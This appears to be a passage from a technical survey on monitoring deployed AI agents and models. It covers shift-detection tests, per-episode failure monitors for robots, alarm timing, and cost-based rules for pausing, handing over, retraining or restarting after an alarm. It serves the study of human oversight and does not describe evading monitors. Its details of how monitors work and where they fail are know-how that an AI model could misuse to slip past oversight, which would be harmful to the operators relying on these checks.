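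These times cover only the test itself. The researchers left out the time needed to load each photograph, run the classifier and compute the embedding. They also left out the time needed to fill a window because it depends on how fast a given drone collects photographs, though they note that it adds to the total delay.

Filling the window can take far longer than running the test. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs 16 seconds to fill the study's smallest window and 64 seconds to fill its largest. Because the windows did not overlap, it can take almost twice as long after a shift begins to fill a window with only shifted photographs.

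A faster camera would fill the window sooner, but with less varied images. At 30 frames per second, a drone collects 16 frames in about half a second, all showing nearly the same ground. The experiments used separate photographs of different places, so their detection rates would not apply to such a window.

### Monitors that watch a single episode

Other monitors are designed to predict whether the current episode will fail. Many recent ones are for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, the monitor computes a score from the model's internal activity, its planned movements or the camera images, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Most of these monitors are trained on recorded episodes, often including failures, so they can recognise a familiar kind of problem without collecting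 a new window of inputs.

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, has two parts because failures differ in urgency. The first part checks whether the robot's successive plans agree where they overlap in time, since a robot that keeps changing its plan may collide with something. The second part uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. This part can be slower because a stalled robot does not need an immediate response. The two parts, running in parallel, detected over 97% of failures in tests with one type of learned policy.

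*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured when alarms came relative to the start of a failure. The researchers trained a small network on the robot model's internal activity, labelling each episode only by its final outcome. They then used GPT-5.2 to mark, in videos of the failed episodes, the first frame in which the robot made an irreversible mistake or clearly could not recover.

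In simulations with two robot models, the alarms came before the marked frame by an average of 2% to 8% of the episode's length, or half a second to two seconds in a 25-second episode. An earlier monitor, SAFE-MLP, was late in three of four comparisons, in one case by an average of 27% of the episode.

These alarms came early partly because the thresholds were lenient. The researchers averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25% of successful episodes, and stricter thresholds delayed the alarms. The average lead also covers only the failures a monitor detected, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures can appear faster than one that catches most failures. In another comparison, *ReAP* (2026) found that one monitor had a longer average lead but detected relatively few failures, while another was more accurate but raised its alarms late.

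Computing time matters more within an episode. The monitor by Park and colleagues took about 0.001 seconds per step, while a vision-language model that judged the video took 2.3 seconds. The larger model could finish only two checks in the 4.7 seconds before a typical failed grasp on the real robot described above.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses only a robot's planned movements. It checks for plans that keep changing and for unusually large movements, and each check takes about 3 milliseconds. In simulations, it often raised an alarm before a person could see that anything was wrong. On a real humanoid robot, without retraining, it gave the right answer in only six of 12 trials on one new picking task and five of 12 on another. Two rival monitors gave at most three right answers per task.

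A distribution shift can make a trained monitor unreliable. In the recorded runs that Jadhav and colleagues studied, a monitor that stayed fixed gave a failed episode a higher score than a successful one 62% of the time on its original task. This fell to 54% after the task or the robot's software changed, compared with 50% for guessing. A batch-level test used alongside such a monitor can therefore warn the operator that the monitor may need retraining.

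### When an early alarm is still too late

Researchers mean different things by an early alarm:

| Source | An alarm is early if it comes before |
|---|---|
| *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* | the failure |
| Park and colleagues | the start of the failure, as judged from video |
| Jadhav and colleagues | the time at which the shortest successful run of the task ended |

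None of these shows directly that a pause at the time of the alarm would have helped. Jadhav and colleagues state this limitation themselves.

To find the last useful moment, researchers have to test interventions at different times. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot arm that carries an object at high speed on a flat plate, with only friction holding the object in place. They replayed each failed movement and applied an emergency stop halfway through. If the object still fell, they tried an earlier stop, and if it stayed on, they tried a later one. They repeated this until they found the last step at which stopping still kept the object on the plate. They used the same procedure with a physical robot.

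A late emergency stop can throw the object off the plate. Suppose the plate moves at 1 metre per second, the coefficient of friction is 0.3, and the arm brakes at 10 metres per second squared. The plate stops after 5 cm, but the object takes 17 cm to stop, so it slides 12 cm across the plate. If it was within 12 cm of the front edge when braking began, it falls off.

An alarm can also be too early to be useful. Shangguan and colleagues tested several existing out-of-distribution detectors on these fast movements. The detectors caught every failure, but only because they raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. In the simulations, these alarms came on average 8% to 27% of the way through the movement.

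Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, looked for the last moment in longer tasks when a simulated robot could still recover. They saved the robot's complete state every few steps. After a failure, they restarted it several times from each saved state, with small random disturbances, and counted how often it succeeded. They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%. They also tried a recovery routine in which the robot stops, puts down anything it is holding, backs away and starts again.

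One robot model failed in 66 episodes, each limited to 220 steps. If the robot simply carried on, only 14 of these episodes had any recoverable state, and the last such state came at a median of step 44. With a recovery routine, 33 episodes did, and the median rose to step 64. A monitor that looked for a lack of movement detected 88% of the failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average, which was usually too late to rescue the attempt.

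The last recoverable state, meaning the last one from which the robot could be expected to succeed by carrying on, could also come well before any obvious problem. When the robot later dropped an object, that state came a median of 34 steps before the drop. Even an alarm 20 steps before such a drop would typically come 14 steps after the last recoverable state.

Even an alarm at a random time would have come after the last recoverable state in about 73% of the recoverable episodes, so the monitors were only part of the reason the alarms were late. The time available also depended on the response. For a second robot model, the median last recoverable state came at step 90 if the robot carried on, but at step 70 with the recovery routine. All the failures were tasks that the robot did not finish in time, so a later stop could still have saved time. If the harm had been a collision, the deadline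 for a pause would have been different.

Some alarms do come early enough. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers prepared recovery routines. In 40 trials of a packing task, a real robot had 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, which was fast enough because the robot could still correct these failures after they happened.

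## Deciding whether to pause after an alarm

Pausing may be the wrong response even when an alarm comes in time to stop the agent. The alarm may be false, the shift may be harmless, and stopping has its own drawbacks.

### How often an alarm is genuine

When one window in 1,000 was shifted, only about 2% of the parcel test's alarms were genuine. A test with a power of 90% and a significance level of 1% would raise that to only about 8%. Out of 100,000 windows, 90 of the 100 shifted ones would raise an alarm, and so would 999 of the 99,900 others.

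Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

odds of a shift after an alarm = odds before it × power / α.

Here an alarm multiplies the odds by 90, from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 11. If the next window also raises an alarm, the odds rise to about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, but waiting for that window to fill delays the decision. With a stricter test, at α = 0.1% and a power of 70%, 41% of first alarms would be genuine.

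The calculation for two alarms assumes that the shift persists and that false alarms in successive windows are independent. The second assumption fails if an unusual reference sample makes false alarms cluster.

The share of shifted windows also varies over time. If one window in 20 is shifted in the week after a software update, an alarm that week has an 83% chance of being genuine. An operator can estimate these shares from past investigations of alarms.

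### The expected cost of pausing

Let q be the chance that an alarm is genuine and the shift is harmful. Let H be the harm that a pause would then prevent, and C the cost of stopping. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

q · H > C.

Suppose half of all genuine shifts are harmful, so q, the probability that a harmful shift is under way, is about 4% after one alarm. Stopping the parcel robot for an inspection costs $200 in lost work, and a pause during a harmful shift saves $3,000 worth of glassware. The expected saving is $124, less than the cost of stopping, so the robot should keep working. After a second alarm, q is about 45% and the expected saving is $1,335, so the operator should pause the robot.

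H includes only harm that a pause can still prevent. If the time to harm has already passed, H is zero, even if the operator is certain that the inputs have shifted.

C includes any danger from stopping. A drone that switches off its motors in flight falls, so it has to pause by hovering or landing, and hovering drains the battery. If an emergency landing has a 1% chance of destroying a $10,000 drone, that risk adds $100 to C. The arm in the experiments by Shangguan and colleagues could throw its load off the plate if it braked suddenly. Before any alarm occurs, the operator of a machine like these has to work out how to stop it safely.

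### Interventions that spoil successful runs

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often an intervention ruins a task that would otherwise have succeeded. A small "critic" model monitored language-model agents and predicted whether they would fail. When it predicted a likely failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

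Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interventions, r the share of those failures that the interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

so interventions help only if p > d / (r + d).

The critic predicted failures well, giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 94% of the time. But on a set of multi-step questions, the interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5%, even in its best setting. In their best settings, a second agent lost 2.3 percentage points and a third lost nothing.

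Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating p, r and d from 50 trial tasks before using a critic. They tried this on simulated household tasks, where one agent failed 89% of the time. They estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, which gives a threshold of 82% and a predicted gain of 4.7 percentage points. The best gain on all 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The estimate of d is rough because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run.

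A true pause may do less damage than these interventions. If the agent can resume exactly where it stopped and the task can wait, d should be close to zero. It will be higher if, say, a website logs the agent out during the pause.

The best response can also differ between situations with the same risk of failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's household tasks up to a chosen point and then tried each option: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Where quitting was best, the expert could not rescue the task at an acceptable cost either.

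Training the predictor on the results of handing over instead of on failures cut the average loss compared with the best option from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where quitting is worth 0. More accurate risk probabilities did not help. Rescaling one confidence score reduced its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left decision quality unchanged, because it kept the situations in the same order.

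Zhang and colleagues then tested a controller trained this way on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when needed. It handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that used the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. But on two sets of reasoning questions, the new approach brought only small gains.

### The cost of acting on robot alarms

In the RESCUE experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also asked whether acting on a monitor's alarms does more good than harm. They ran 1,562 episodes with simulated robots, of which 262 failed, and did 128,340 restarts from saved states.

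The number of failures that count as recoverable depends somewhat on the standard. When the robot model with 66 failures carried on, 18 of them were recoverable by a 30% standard, 14 by the 50% standard, and 13 by a 70% standard. The last recoverable state came at a median of step 40 out of 220 with the 30% standard and step 32 with the 70% standard.

The recovery routine made more of these failures recoverable, but it did not always help. In one test where the researchers added noise to the robot's movements to make it fail more often, 50 of 51 failures had a recoverable state if the robot carried on, but only 43 did if it used the routine. With the routine, the chance of recovery fell and later rose again in eight of 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely.

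The time comparison assumes a simple response to an alarm, in which the system abandons the attempt, resets the scene and tries again. A reset takes 1 unit of time, and a typical successful attempt takes 0.1 units. An attempt that would fail needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded adds a reset and at least one more attempt.

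Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures detected, s the saving per detected failure and c the cost of a false alarm. Acting on alarms is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate among successful attempts is below

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · s/c.

For the monitor that checked for a lack of movement, p was 13.7%, d was 88%, s was 0.09 and c was 1.24, so f* was about 1%. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate on new episodes was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save about 11 units by stopping failures early and waste about 78 on false alarms. Acting on its alarms raised the cost per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save more than it wasted only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

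None of the monitors clearly reduced costs for the two main robot models. Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but still wasn't clearly better than ignoring the alarms. With thresholds chosen to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new episodes. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 added 0.004 to the cost per task, compared with 0.08 for the movement monitor. Alarms were more useful when failures were common. In a test where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor reduced the cost per task by 0.04.

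The simulated failures were all timeouts, which broke nothing, so early stopping looks less valuable here than it would for a robot that can do damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and every correct alarm prevented that damage, the movement monitor would break even by the same formula, despite its 7.25% false-alarm rate.

### From drift signals to a handover

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, present a system called Drift2Act that chooses a response automatically. It monitors a classifier and repeats these steps:

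1. Compare the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 reference inputs. The signals include the MMD between their embeddings, the success of a classifier at telling the two samples apart, and the change in the model's average uncertainty.
2. Update the probabilities of four possible states: no shift, covariate shift, concept shift, and a shift in one subgroup. The update uses the previous probabilities and what the signals looked like in simulated shifts of each kind.
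3. Choose between 8 and 64 recent inputs at random, obtain their labels, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. Strong signals or a bound close to the limit lead to more labels.
4. If the bound is within the tolerance of 20%, pick the cheap response with the best balance of expected benefit and cost. The options are to do nothing, recalibrate the model's probabilities, adapt the model to recent inputs, or request more labels.
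5. If the bound is above the tolerance, hand inputs over to a person or another fallback, and schedule a return to an earlier model or a full retraining.

The table shows the reported results for tissue images from a series of hospitals. A violation is a step at which the error rate exceeds the tolerance, and recovery time is the number of steps from the start of a shift until the error rate is back within the tolerance.

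| Method | Total cost | Violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Lamaakal and colleagues prove that, with at least 95% probability, the bound never falls below the average error rate in the window that supplies the labels. But this window covers 1,024 steps and ends 50 steps in the past, because labels arrive 50 steps late. If the error rate suddenly jumps from 5% to 50%, the average over the window stays below 20% for about 390 steps. The bound could therefore stay within the tolerance all that time without violating the guarantee, even though half of the model's answers are wrong. In practice, the bound would probably exceed the tolerance sooner because it includes a safety margin. If labels took months to arrive, as in fraud detection,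 the guarantee would not cover the current error rate.

In the experiments, the average recovery time rose from 54 steps with no delay to 62 with a delay of 50 and 78 with a delay of 100. The longest delay also led to one violation.

The safety margin causes a different problem. With n labels and an allowed error probability δ, it is at least

√( ln(π²n² / (6δ)) / (2n) ).

For 64 labels and δ = 5%, this is 0.30. The bound would exceed the 20% tolerance even if the model got all 64 right, so the system should hand over at every step. To avoid handing over, it would need at least 173 labels with no errors, and more over time because the method divides δ among all the steps. Yet the reported rate of unnecessary interventions is only 10% of steps.

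The table also contradicts the paper's definitions. It reports zero violations, but if the error rate took 62 steps to return to the tolerance, there must have been at least 62. The published results are therefore not good evidence that the guarantee works. The basic design could still be useful with a tighter bound. For a single check planned in advance, 64 correct answers out of 64 would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.6%.

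### Graded responses

An operator can respond to an alarm with measures short of a full pause. Keeping more detailed logs takes few resources and helps with the next decision, though it prevents no harm by itself. The operator can also require a person to approve irreversible actions while the agent continues with everything else.

Suppose such approvals cost $40 in staff time and would prevent $2,400 of the $3,000 in damage to glassware. The expected net savings are then:

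| Response | Cost | Damage prevented if the shift is harmful | Net saving after one alarm | Net saving after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible acts | $40 | $2,400 | $59 | $1,028 |
| Full pause | $200 | $3,000 | −$76 | $1,135 |

Approvals are the better response to a single alarm. A full pause becomes better once the chance of a harmful shift exceeds 27%.

A batch-level alarm can also justify stricter checks on single inputs. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous under normal conditions, and one in 100 is dangerous during a harmful shift. If an alarm has an 8% chance of indicating such a shift, the next request has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being dangerous. A per-input check should therefore block requests on weaker evidence than it required before the alarm.

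Suppose, for example, that the check's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for ordinary requests and 2 for dangerous ones. If letting a dangerous request through is 100 times as bad as blocking any request, the best threshold falls from 3.3 to 2.2 after the alarm. The check then blocks 42% of dangerous requests instead of 10%, and 1.4% of ordinary ones instead of 0.05%. The operator can restore the old threshold if further windows look normal.

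Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested one system of graded responses on 13 streams of tabular data. After a drift alarm, the system retrains the classifier only if at least 70% of the labels it needs have arrived and accuracy has dropped by at least 5 points. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the old model. A retrained model first handles 20% of inputs, then all of them, and the system goes back to the old model if the new one does worse.

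This caution did not always help. When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or after every alarm did best or tied for best on all 13 streams. The graded system beat both of these policies and a policy of never responding on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was high. On one of the four, that penalty had to equal the penalty for 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. The system did avoid some unnecessary retraining on a stream with one sudden artificial shift, where it retrained 60 times before the shift over 30 runs, while the policy of retraining after every alarm did so 510 times. But when Sadeghian and colleagues removed the trial stage for new models, results improved on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials had rejected many models that would have helped.

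These experiments counted every error equally, so they do not show how the system would handle rare disasters. They also used classifiers, as did the Drift2Act experiments. The studies by Vasudev, Zhang and Ahmedt-Aristizabal used agents that act, but their alarms came from monitors of individual tasks, not from two-sample tests. None of these five studies tested a batch-level alarm that makes the system require human approval for irreversible actions or apply stricter checks to an agent's individual inputs.

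### Deciding when to restart

A paused agent completes no new episodes, so a detector that compares whole episodes has nothing new to test, and its last result remains an alarm however long the operator waits. Some inputs may still arrive. For example, a camera above the conveyor belt can photograph parcels while the robot is off, which could show that a supplier has gone back to its old wrapping. But the camera can't show whether the gripper still slips, because the robot has to pick something up to test that.

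A pause is easier to manage with a classifier, since its inputs usually keep arriving. When faulty input data cause the system of Sadeghian and colleagues to drop a new model, it suspends retraining until it has received 200 clean inputs in a row or a time limit expires. They compared this rule with a fixed waiting period of 5,000 inputs on a stream where a genuine shift came 500 inputs after a data fault ended. In all 30 runs, their rule allowed retraining to resume before the shift, while the fixed period was still in force when the shift began. Average accuracy was 67% with their rule and 62% with the fixed period.

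The researchers designed this stream after an earlier test showed no clear difference in accuracy between the two rules. If the shift had begun 200 inputs sooner, both rules would still have been blocking retraining at that point. The experiment therefore shows that a restart rule tied to the cause of the pause can work better than a fixed delay, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

For an agent, the operator usually has to create new evidence. The agent can propose actions without carrying them out, while a person compares them with the right ones. This is safe, but it doesn't show how the agent would react to the results of its own actions. Supervised trials, such as having the parcel robot handle unbreakable dummies, do show this. The trials should cover the mix of tasks the agent will face after the restart, including those that triggered the alarm.

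A two-sample test with no alarm is not enough to justify a restart, especially after only a few trials, when its power is low. The operator should instead ask for evidence that the failure rate is acceptable. If the agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials in a row without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. An operator who cannot run that many trials can restart the system in stages, first requiring approval for irreversible actions and then removing that requirement.

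The detector's data also needs updating before the restart. If the operator has fixed the cause, for instance by cleaning a camera lens, the old reference sample is still valid, but the detector should discard the data from before the repair. If the operator has accepted the change, such as a new supplier's wrapping, the old reference sample would keep setting off alarms, so the operator can replace it with inputs from the successful trials. If the operator used the window that raised the alarm as the new reference sample without first checking that the agent works under those conditions, the detector would treat a possibly harmful shift as normal.
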